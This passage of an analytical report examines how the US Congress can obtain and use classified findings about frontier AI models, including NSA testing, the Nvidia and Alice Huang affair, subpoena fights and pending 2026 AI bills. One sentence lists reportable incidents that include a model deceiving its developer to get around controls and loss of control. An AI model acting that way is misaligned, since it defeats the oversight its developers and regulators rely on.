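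The duties in section 3092 apply only as far as is consistent with protecting "sensitive intelligence sources and methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The committees have generally read this as permission to delay a report, limit its audience or leave out an informant's name, but presidents have sometimes claimed a right to withhold the matter altogether. The committees can cite section 3091, under which nothing in the Act authorises an agency to withhold information from them on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorised disclosure. But the Act sets no penalty for failing to report, and a committee may never learn that a report is missing.

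These sections cover threat findings more clearly than capability findings. If the NSA intercepts messages showing that a foreign service has copied a model's weights, the interception is an intelligence activity. It is less clear that testing an American company's model with the company's consent is one. The Act doesn't define "intelligence activity", except to include covert actions and financial intelligence. The committees could argue that the NSA is an intelligence agency and that a model's skill at breaking into networks bears directly on the agency's spying. The NSA could answer that the tests are part of its other job, protecting government networks. Congress could settle the question by passing a law that specifically requires the NSA to report the tests.

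### The Gang of Eight

The Gang of Eight consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking members (the most senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees. Section 3093 lets the president report a covert action to these eight instead of the full committees if he determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make this essential. He must give his reasons in writing. Within 180 days he must either give all the committees' members access or explain why he still can't. Meanwhile, the committees' other members are entitled to a general description.

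This rule applies only to covert action, meaning an operation to influence conditions abroad while hiding the US government's role. A secret operation to corrupt a foreign laboratory's training data would probably qualify. The definition excludes activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, and traditional counterintelligence, meaning work to detect and counter foreign spies. Most threat findings come from these activities, so section 3093 does not authorize the president to restrict them to eight people. NSA tests of a commercial model also fall outside the definition. Officials nevertheless limit briefings on other sensitive subjects to the same eight people, relying on custom and on the exception in section 3092.

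By custom, the eight attend without staff, take no notes away and do not tell the rest of their committees what they heard. Senator Jay Rockefeller, then vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, was briefed on a warrantless surveillance programme under these conditions in 2003. He wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he could not consult staff or a lawyer. A member briefed on an AI test would find it at least as hard to evaluate. To judge a report that a model passed the threshold, they would need to know how many attempts it had, what tools the testers gave it and how well a skilled human would have done. Few politicians would think to ask all this without a technical adviser.

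### Briefings for a whole chamber

No general law requires the executive to brief all senators or all representatives. A party leader requests a briefing, and the administration decides whether to give one, whom to send and how much to disclose. Members meet in a secure room without their phones, and officials usually limit what they reveal because the audience is so large. The main advantage is that everyone who would vote on a bill hears the same account. However, if 100 senators shared a 90-minute session, each would have less than a minute for questions.

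The table sets out the usual practice. Officials and committee chairs can agree on different terms.

| Channel | Who attends | Staff and notes | Whom members may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committee | Members of that committee | Cleared staff attend; notes stay in secure rooms | Each other and cleared committee staff; outsiders only under committee rules |
| Gang of Eight | The eight leaders | Usually no staff; no notes taken away | Usually only each other |
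| Whole chamber | All senators or all representatives | Few aides; no classified notes taken away | Others who attended; cleared aides if the briefers agree |
| Another committee | Its members, if the agency accepts their need-to-know | Cleared staff, by agreement | Each other and cleared committee staff |
| Staff briefing | Cleared committee or leadership staff | Notes stay in secure rooms | The members they work for, if those members may receive it |

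### Which committee oversees the AI tests

Three departments run the testing framework, and each answers to different committees. The Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees oversee much of the Treasury's work. The NSA answers to the intelligence and armed services committees, and CISA to the two homeland security committees. Bills to regulate AI developers go mainly to the Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce committees, neither of which has primary responsibility for any of the three departments.

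Suppose the Senate Commerce Committee is drafting a bill to make the tests mandatory and wants to know how many models have passed the threshold and whether any developer refused to take part. The committee oversees NIST, but NIST is only consulted under EO 14409 and may not have the results. If the committee asks the NSA, the agency can reply that the committee's members have no need-to-know. The intelligence committees could help, because section 3091 requires them to alert other committees to intelligence matters that need their attention. But they would first have to get the results themselves and decide that the Commerce Committee needed them.

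The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* says that AI touches subjects including national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and that responsibility is scattered across committees that rarely act together. One solution would be a single committee on AI with cleared staff. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, declined in October to rule out a select panel. But Democrats won both chambers in November, and some of the incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position.

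House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents through members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus is an informal group with no right to classified information, so it would depend on what those contacts were free to share.

### Senators' requests about the testing framework

Democratic senators asked for information about the government's handling of frontier models at least four times between August and October 2026. They first asked on 3 August, after the government had restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked officials to explain, within 30 days, the policy on limiting access, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They wanted an unclassified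 answer "with a classified annex if necessary". Putting secret material in a separate annex makes it harder to keep the whole answer secret because of one sensitive passage. Warner asked about the policy by letter even though he was in the Gang of Eight as vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee.

On 14 September Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators. He had three questions, as *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports:

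- How does the government test frontier models before release, and how does it assess severe risks?
- What is it doing to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China?
- How will it defend hospitals, water systems, power grids and other infrastructure against attacks that use AI?

Schumer's statement gave no date for a briefing and did not name the officials he wanted to hear from. As a member of the Gang of Eight, he could have sought a private briefing, but he requested one for all senators, who would have to vote on AI bills and had no regular channel for such information.

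Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, and Richard Blumenthal instead wrote to the Treasury on 28 September, asking it to explain the secret, voluntary tests. In the first week of October they wrote again, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials, and asked for answers by 19 October. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes the second letter as a demand for answers about industry's influence on the framework.

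The fullest press account of the senators' request is 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that a May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days of testing with a limited group of users, and would have let the government block a model that posed unacceptable risks. They said these terms changed after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. They asked for the drafts, for records of meetings with companies, and for a 31-question survey that the National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent to industry. They also asked what capabilities and risks the tests cover, which benchmarks they use, and what the government does when a model fails.

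Officials could answer many of these questions without revealing secrets. Listing meetings with executives or describing what happens after a failed test would not help anyone attack a computer network. The questions about benchmarks are harder to answer because EO 14409 makes the benchmarking process classified. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. However, the Justice Department applies that rule to requests from a chamber or a committee, usually made through its chair, and not to letters from individual members. The senators who wrote were all in the minority, so none of them chaired a committee.

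Public reporting through early December shows no reply to any of the letters and no briefing of all senators in response to Schumer's demand. A reply could have gone unannounced, but a briefing for 100 senators would be hard to keep secret.

### The Alice Huang case

Congress received more information about a threat finding that had already appeared in the press. The finding involves Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia's chips, was diverting chips to China in breach of export controls. They also suspected that Alice Huang, a senior executive at Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang, had ties to Chinese intelligence.

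Megaspeed denies any breach and China denies that Alice Huang is a spy, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. Reuters could not reach her, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with her but says he did not believe she was a spy and does not believe he gave her sensitive information. Most of what the public knows about the intelligence comes from unnamed officials.

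**Late 2024 to autumn 2025.** US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, after a Commerce Department official visited a Malaysian data centre and saw Nvidia hardware still in its packaging. Business Today's *Chinese intelligence asset got close to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* attributes this account to the New York Times. US officials later told congressional staff that Alice Huang had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security since at least spring 2025.

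*Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, by New York Times reporters Swan, Haberman and colleagues (2026), reports that surveillance of a woman revealed her close relationship with Huang. It also reports that officials briefed Trump in about autumn 2025 and that he chose not to act. At around the same time, the FBI warned some lawmakers about her, according to CNN reporting summarised in The White Rabbit Report's *The White Rabbit Digest (No. 13)* (2026). It is unclear whether those lawmakers sat on the intelligence committees or whether the FBI mentioned Huang to them. Trump has said the concerns "could have been mentioned" but did not make much of an impact on him.

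In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Lau and colleagues report. In spring 2026 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw a classified memo about the risk. CBS News names the vice president, the treasury and commerce secretaries, the trade representative, the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA director among its recipients, but no member of Congress. In July 2026 former officials told the House intelligence committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

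The Times published its first report on 29 October 2026. Nvidia replied that its chief executive's dealings with Alice Huang were normal meetings with a customer, and that such customers received no trade secrets or information relevant to national security. The chief executive admitted the affair on 8 November. Intelligence officials briefed the Gang of Eight the next day, Jeffries told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers briefed on Nvidia affair as security concerns mount* (2026). He added that Congress would need "a full briefing specifically as it relates to the Nvidia issue". According to CNN, as relayed by The White Rabbit Report, the meeting lasted a little over an hour and Jeffries said it was mostly about the war in Iran, which may be why he wanted another.

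On 24 November, staff of both intelligence committees and of the chambers' leaders received a two-hour classified briefing about Alice Huang, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in the Hindustan Times, *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*. Officials from the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence's office gave a broad overview. They had no evidence that China had directed her to spy on Jensen Huang and no sign that she had passed on anything significant. *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the officials left out the most sensitive intelligence. They also did not provide Rubio's memo, although both committees had asked for it.

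**1 to 3 December.** Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang answered questions under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, and of the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned him. They said they planned to release a transcript. Lawmakers told reporters that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted Huang in testimony the next day, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee, which also oversees export controls. He acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold restricted chips to smugglers.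 He also said the government had never given him a defensive briefing, which warns Americans that foreign spies may be targeting them, according to IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Says US Never Briefed Him on Alleged Chinese Spy*.

### Who knew, and what they could do

The president reportedly knew about the finding about a year before the Gang of Eight briefing, which came 11 days after the Times report. The first reported briefing for the committees' staff came 15 days after that. In the meantime, the administration approved the H200 sales. Jensen Huang also resigned on 12 November, as Nvidia's board reportedly prepared to oust him, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened. No public evidence shows that Trump's relationship with Huang influenced the decision on chip sales, but the committees could have examined that question if they had known about the finding in time.

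The lawmakers the FBI warned in 2025 were the only members of Congress reported to have known early. They could have questioned the FBI in private or urged an intelligence committee to investigate, but they could not have told the public and might not have known enough to see how the warning was relevant to chip sales. The Gang of Eight learned more, but only after the press had published the main allegations. The committees' staff probably had the best opportunity in Congress to test the finding because they could question analysts from several agencies, though they did not have the memo.

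Rubio's memo matters because the agencies' public position appears to have changed. The Times reported in October that officials had concluded Alice Huang was an intelligence asset passing information to Beijing. In November the Justice Department maintained that it had not concluded she was a spy, and some officials considered her links to Chinese intelligence circumstantial. The earlier reports may have overstated the case, or the agencies may have become more cautious once the press paid attention. A document from the spring would show how confident they were before the story broke.

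Section 3092 probably entitles the intelligence committees to the intercepts and agency reports behind the memo, unless the exception for sensitive matters applies. Their right to the memo itself is less clear, because Rubio oversaw it while serving as the president's national security adviser, and presidents often claim that advice from White House staff is privileged. It is not publicly known what grounds, if any, the administration gave for withholding the memo.

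Some caution was reasonable. According to Swan and colleagues, the surveillance of Alice Huang was still ongoing in October, and a leak could have ended it. The FBI had open criminal investigations, and an early suspicion about two named people might have been wrong. These reasons would justify telling only a few members in 2025 and withholding the details of the surveillance. They are weaker reasons for giving committee staff only a broad overview in late November, when newspapers had already reported much of the story.

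The committees that questioned Jensen Huang in December could examine Nvidia's conduct, but he said he knew nothing about the intelligence. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the House intelligence committee would join the interview on 1 December. WXXI News lists only the two other committees, so the committee with the strongest legal claim to see the intelligence was not among those questioning him.

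## What Congress can do when it is refused or sworn to secrecy

Both intelligence committees asked for Rubio's memo about Alice Huang and did not get it. Their next step would be a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Congress can also withhold money, block nominations or pass a law requiring a report, but an administration willing to wait can often outlast these measures. Members who do see a secret finding are not allowed to repeat it, so they cannot use it to persuade the public, or most of their colleagues, that the country needs a new law.

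### Subpoenas and contempt

Each chamber's rules let its committees issue subpoenas, either by majority vote or through the chair. The Supreme Court confirmed this power in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). A Senate committee investigating Harry Daugherty's conduct as Attorney General had ordered his brother Mally, a banker, to testify. Mally did not appear, and the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The justices upheld the arrest because they considered the power to compel testimony essential to a legislature's work. They presumed that the Senate wanted the testimony to help it make laws, although the resolution ordering the investigation did not say so.

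The Court was less deferential to Congress in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), after three House committees subpoenaed President Trump's personal financial records from his accountants and banks. Chief Justice Roberts told lower courts to consider whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena was broader than necessary, how well Congress had documented its legislative purpose, and how much the subpoena would burden the president. The committee that had subpoenaed the accountants settled with Trump in 2022, more than three years after issuing its subpoena.

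*Mazars* concerned private papers, so it does not directly govern a demand for NSA test results. Government lawyers would probably cite it anyway, and a committee could prepare by tying each request to a bill. For example, a committee deciding whether mandatory tests should apply to small developers needs to know how many models have passed the threshold and who made them. It would struggle to justify asking for the test problems themselves.

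If a witness ignores a subpoena, the chamber has to enforce it. Neither chamber has arrested anyone since the 1930s, and it seems unlikely that the Senate would arrest the Director of the NSA. A chamber can instead vote to hold the witness in contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Since 1984 its lawyers have maintained that the contempt statute does not apply to an official who withholds information because the president has claimed executive privilege. The House held Attorneys General Eric Holder, William Barr and Merrick Garland in contempt in 2012, 2019 and 2024, and the department prosecuted none of them. Peter Navarro, a former Trump adviser, served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena, but President Biden had declined to claim privilege on his behalf.

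A chamber can also sue for a court order compelling compliance. A federal statute lets the Senate do this, but not against officials who refuse on grounds the executive branch has authorised. The House has no comparable statute, so it votes to authorise each suit and then has to persuade the courts that it may sue.

Congress can compel companies more easily than officials. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-ads website, for documents about sex trafficking. He refused, the Senate voted 96–0 to sue him, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016. An AI developer that refused to hand over its own test results could expect similar treatment, unless the president intervened as Ford did in the AT&T case.

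### The McGahn lawsuit

The House's attempt to question Don McGahn shows how long a suit against the executive can take. McGahn had been Trump's White House counsel and an important witness in Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. The White House claimed that Congress could not compel the president's close advisers to testify at all.

| Date | Event |
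|---|---|
| 22 April 2019 | The House Judiciary Committee subpoenas McGahn |
| 21 May 2019 | He stays away from the hearing on Trump's instructions |
| 7 August 2019 | The committee sues |
| 25 November 2019 | A district judge orders him to appear |
| 28 February 2020 | An appeals panel rules that the committee cannot sue |
| 7 August 2020 | The full appeals court reverses the panel |
| 31 August 2020 | The panel rules against the committee on another ground, that no statute authorises its suit |
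| 12 May 2021 | The committee and the Justice Department, now under Biden, announce a deal |
| 4 June 2021 | McGahn answers questions in a closed interview |

The full court had agreed to reconsider the second panel ruling, but the parties settled before it could. The courts have therefore not resolved whether the House needs a statute to sue. The committee waited 774 days, or about 25 months, and Trump had left office by the end.

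AI models can change a great deal in that time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a skilled human would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time of one version of this measure at 4.2 months. Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At four months per doubling:

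25.4 ÷ 4 ≈ 6.4 doublings, and 2^6.4 ≈ 80

If a model could handle one-hour tasks when the committee issued its subpoena, models at the time of the interview could handle tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks. A finding about the first model would therefore be of little use in judging the later ones.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, which would produce about 12-fold growth. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody has confirmed that the trend continues to 80 hours. A model that completes tasks 80 times longer is also not necessarily 80 times more dangerous. McGahn's case is only one dispute, and others were longer or shorter. A House committee subpoenaed documents about Operation Fast and Furious, a failed gun-trafficking investigation, in 2011 and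 did not settle with the Justice Department until 2019. The Backpage dispute lasted ten months, during which the four-month doubling time would produce about sixfold growth.

House subpoenas also expire at the end of each two-year Congress. If a committee subpoenaed the NSA on the first day of the new Congress in January 2027, a dispute as long as McGahn's would outlast the subpoena by about six weeks. The next House could issue a new one, as the Judiciary Committee did in 2021, but only if its majority still wanted the documents.

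### Money, nominations and mandatory reports

Congress can withhold part of an agency's budget until the agency supplies information. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 withheld a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until the office gave Congress material including unedited video of military strikes on suspected drug boats. Travel money is a sensible choice because an agency can do without some of it. If Congress instead withheld the NSA's money for testing AI models, the agency might stop the tests and have no findings to report. A president can veto a bill that contains such a condition, or sign the bill and say that he considers the condition unconstitutional.

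Senators can use nominations to press an agency for information without passing a law. A hold is a senator's objection to a quick vote on a nominee. In November 2023, Senator Ron Wyden placed a hold on Timothy Haugh, the nominee for Director of the NSA, and demanded that the agency say publicly whether it bought Americans' location and browsing data. The NSA admitted the following month that it bought some internet records without warrants, and the Senate confirmed Haugh.

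Because EO 14409 lets the Director of the NSA set the threshold, a senator could also use a hold on a future nominee for that post as leverage over the testing framework. But Senate leaders can overcome a hold by taking the time to hold a formal vote, and a hold is useless when no important post is vacant. A president can also leave an acting official in charge, sometimes for many months.

The most direct remedy for a missing report is a law that requires one. Congress usually asks for an unclassified report that "may include a classified annex". That wording lets officials decide what belongs in the annex, and they may put nearly everything there.

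After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Congress passed a law requiring the Director of National Intelligence to produce an unclassified report on who was responsible. The law, signed in December 2019, gave him 30 days. In February 2020 he sent Congress a classified response and said he could not publish more without endangering intelligence sources and methods. The director under President Biden released a four-page assessment in February 2021, which concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved the operation. A year earlier, the government had apparently considered the same conclusion too sensitive to publish. A law on AI findings would be harder to evade if it listed what the public part must contain, such as the number of models tested and the number that passed the threshold.

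### How members can publish a secret finding

Both intelligence committees have a procedure for publishing classified information against the president's wishes. The Senate created its version in 1976, in section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the measure that established its intelligence committee. It works as follows:

1. The committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive branch supplied the information and wants it kept secret, the committee notifies the president and consults the Senate's party leaders.
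3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
4. If he objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes. The resolution sets a deadline for the vote, so opponents cannot delay it indefinitely.

House Rule X, clause 11(g), gives the House committee a similar procedure. A simple majority is enough at each stage in both chambers. No intelligence committee is publicly known to have taken the procedure as far as a full-chamber vote to overrule a president.

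The House committee used the early steps of the procedure in 2018. On 29 January its Republican majority voted to release a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump approved, and the memo became public four days later. The committee then voted unanimously to release the Democrats' reply, but Trump refused to declassify it. The Democrats could have sought a vote of the full House, which Republicans controlled. Instead, they negotiated with the Justice Department and published a redacted version on 24 February. The committee therefore did not test the procedure against a president's objection.

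An individual member can act faster by relying on the Speech or Debate Clause, which shields legislative work from the courts. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel called a late-night meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers and put much of the secret history into the record. He then arranged for Beacon Press to publish it. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and the aide who helped him for what they did at the meeting. The clause did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because printing a book was not part of the Senate's legislative work.

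A senator could therefore read out an NSA finding on the Senate floor, and prosecutors could not charge the senator for the speech. The protection would not cover giving the finding to a reporter or posting it online. It also would not protect an official who had leaked the finding to the senator.

The clause also does not stop a chamber from punishing its own members. House members must swear not to disclose classified information except as House rules allow. Senate Resolution 400 requires the ethics committee to investigate unauthorised disclosures of intelligence information, and the penalties it can recommend include censure, removal from a committee and expulsion. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that the CIA had paid a Guatemalan colonel whom he linked to two killings. His information came from Richard Nuccio, the State Department official whose case led to the 1996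 opinion on access to secrets. The House ethics committee took no action against Torricelli because it found that the rules had been unclear, but Nuccio lost his access to classified information and left the government.

Members stay silent only partly because they fear punishment. A member who discloses a secret may lose a committee seat, and with it the chance to learn more. Agencies may also tell that member's colleagues less in future. And the member may misjudge the harm a disclosure would do. A senator might think it safe to name the test a model passed, without knowing that the test used a software flaw the NSA was exploiting abroad.

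Some members hint instead. In 2011 Senator Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of telephone records. Wyden's warning was accurate, but voters in 2011 had no way to check it or know what to ask their representatives to change. A senator's warning about an unnamed AI model would leave voters in much the same position.

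### The Senate study of CIA interrogation

The Senate intelligence committee's largest attempt to investigate a secret programme and publish the results took almost six years. In March 2009 it voted 14–1 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee had clear authority over the CIA, the agency agreed to open its files, and the new president had already ended the programme. An inquiry into AI tests is unlikely to start under better conditions.

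The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. Under a 2009 agreement, committee staff read them on a computer network the agency had set up in a building it leased in northern Virginia. The agency agreed to give the committee its own section of the network and stay out of it. CIA contractors checked each document before releasing it to the staff, who eventually received more than six million pages. In August 2009, after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation of CIA interrogators, the committee's Republicans withdrew from the study because they expected witnesses to refuse interviews.

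In 2010 committee staff noticed that documents were disappearing from the network. CIA personnel had removed about 920 of them in two batches. According to the committee's chair, Senator Dianne Feinstein, the agency first blamed its contractors and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied giving such an order.

The more serious dispute concerned the Panetta review, a set of internal CIA summaries that staff had found on the network. Feinstein said the summaries supported some of the committee's conclusions, which the CIA was by then contesting. Staff took a printed copy of part of the review to a Senate safe. The CIA said it had never meant to share the review, and in January 2014 its employees searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained it. The agency's acting general counsel also asked the Justice Department to consider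 criminal charges against the staff.

In a Senate floor speech in March 2014, Feinstein described the search and said it might have violated the Constitution. John Brennan, the CIA director, denied that his agency had hacked the committee's computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, or caused others to do so, and that the accusation against the staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein. The Justice Department charged nobody on either side, and a review board appointed by Brennan later recommended no punishment for the five.

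The committee had approved the full study, which was more than 6,700 pages long, in December 2012. In April 2014 it voted 11–3 to seek publication of the executive summary and conclusions. It asked the president to declassify them rather than invoking its power to publish over his objection, and then spent eight months arguing with the White House and the CIA about deletions. The committee published about 525 pages on 9 December 2014.

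The published part concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about them. The CIA accepted some of the criticism but denied systematically misleading anyone, and the committee's Republicans wrote a dissent. The full study remains classified, so outsiders cannot check most of the evidence for either position. Mark Udall, a committee member who had just lost his seat, considered reading secret material into the record under the Speech or Debate Clause. The day after publication, he described parts of the Panetta review on the Senate floor but did not read out the full study.

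The study still put on record facts that the CIA had kept secret for years, and Congress cited the issue when it restricted interrogation methods by law in 2015. An inquiry into AI tests could move much faster because the NSA has probably tested only a few models. But the NSA would probably insist that staff read the results on its own network. A committee that accepted those terms would want a written agreement about who can search its files, and an independent log of any search.

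### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas that the party's members can now only request. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that his party would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas it would print. Democrats could also reissue the letters they sent about the testing framework while in the minority as formal committee demands, and agencies could not use FOIA's exemptions to refuse them.

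Some of this work has started under the Republicans. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the House intelligence committee scheduled a briefing on the Nvidia affair for the second week of December, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick is to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. They consider subpoenas for Nvidia's board likely. The board may be a more productive target than the administration because its members would struggle to claim executive privilege.

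A simple majority can authorise a lawsuit, hold an official in contempt, reject a nominee or publish a classified finding under either chamber's rules. Democrats could therefore overrule a presidential objection to disclosure without any Republican votes. They would have little room for defections on the Senate intelligence committee, where the majority party normally has only one more seat than the minority. A party-line vote to publish would also give agencies a reason to distrust the committee, so its chair would probably threaten such a vote long before holding one.

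Changing the law is harder. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, four more than Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that Trump has bristled at anything that could hold back the industry, and found no consensus on the core of a bill. The Justice Department will still decide whether to prosecute contempt, and the new majority will have to sue or bargain for any document the president withholds.

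### Who the 2026 AI bills would inform

Several bills would give the government more findings about dangerous models. Their sponsors have said much less about whether Congress would see those findings.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally, let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release, and require developers to report incidents. The sponsors' announcement of their outline promises "strong government oversight" but does not mention notice to Congress or the handling of classified findings (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI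 Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a new regulator in the Commerce Department to approve advanced models before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator there, and both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. Under the July version of FRONTIER, developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting.

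In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models but leave incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

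In June, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a less prominent bill that deals with Congress directly, the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. For the most serious incidents, such as evidence that a model can improve itself without human help, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours. The bill would protect classified information and let Commerce share reports with intelligence agencies.

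| Bill | Who tests or reports | Who must be told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators test; developers report incidents | Commerce Department | Hashim and colleagues; Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations test | New regulator in Commerce | Hashim and colleagues |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations test; developers report incidents | New regulator in Commerce | Hashim and colleagues; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
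| Secure AI Development Act | Government tests; incident reports are voluntary | The government | Axios |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers report incidents | Commerce; for the gravest incidents, also congressional leaders and committee chairs | Gladewater Mirror |

Companies and committee leaders have offered similar plans. Anthropic has shared a draft bill that would have outside evaluators report imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants developers to disclose material risks and report serious incidents.

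If findings went to the Commerce Department, the committees that write AI legislation would have a stronger claim to them than they have to the NSA's, because they also oversee much of that department. But most of Commerce is not an intelligence agency, and the duty to keep the intelligence committees informed would not clearly cover its model tests. Commerce officials could still classify a finding that met the conditions of EO 13526. Unless a bill set its own reporting duty, Congress could end up negotiating with Commerce much as it now does with the NSA.

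Of these proposals, Moran's comes closest to solving this problem, but it has two gaps. It covers incidents that developers report, so Congress might never learn of a weakness that only the NSA had found. It would also notify committee chairs but not the senior minority-party members, whom the Gang of Eight rule includes. Congress could close both gaps by requiring notice of the government's own findings and sending notices to the chair and ranking member of each committee.

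The annual defence bill could create such a duty sooner than a separate AI law, because Congress passes one every year and often attaches the intelligence agencies' authorisation to it. Lau and colleagues report that the AI dispute in negotiations over the fiscal 2027 bill is about chip exports, with lawmakers from both parties seeking restrictions that include a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Those restrictions would respond to the Nvidia affair but would not give Congress the results of the NSA's model tests.

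The defence act for fiscal 2026 created a steering committee in the Pentagon to study AI systems more capable than today's, including how adversaries might develop and use them. It also requires a report to the armed services and defence spending committees, due by 31 January 2027, in the new Congress's first month. The steering committee's job is to forecast and plan for future systems, so the report need not include the NSA's results for any particular model.

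## Court review of government actions that rest on secret findings

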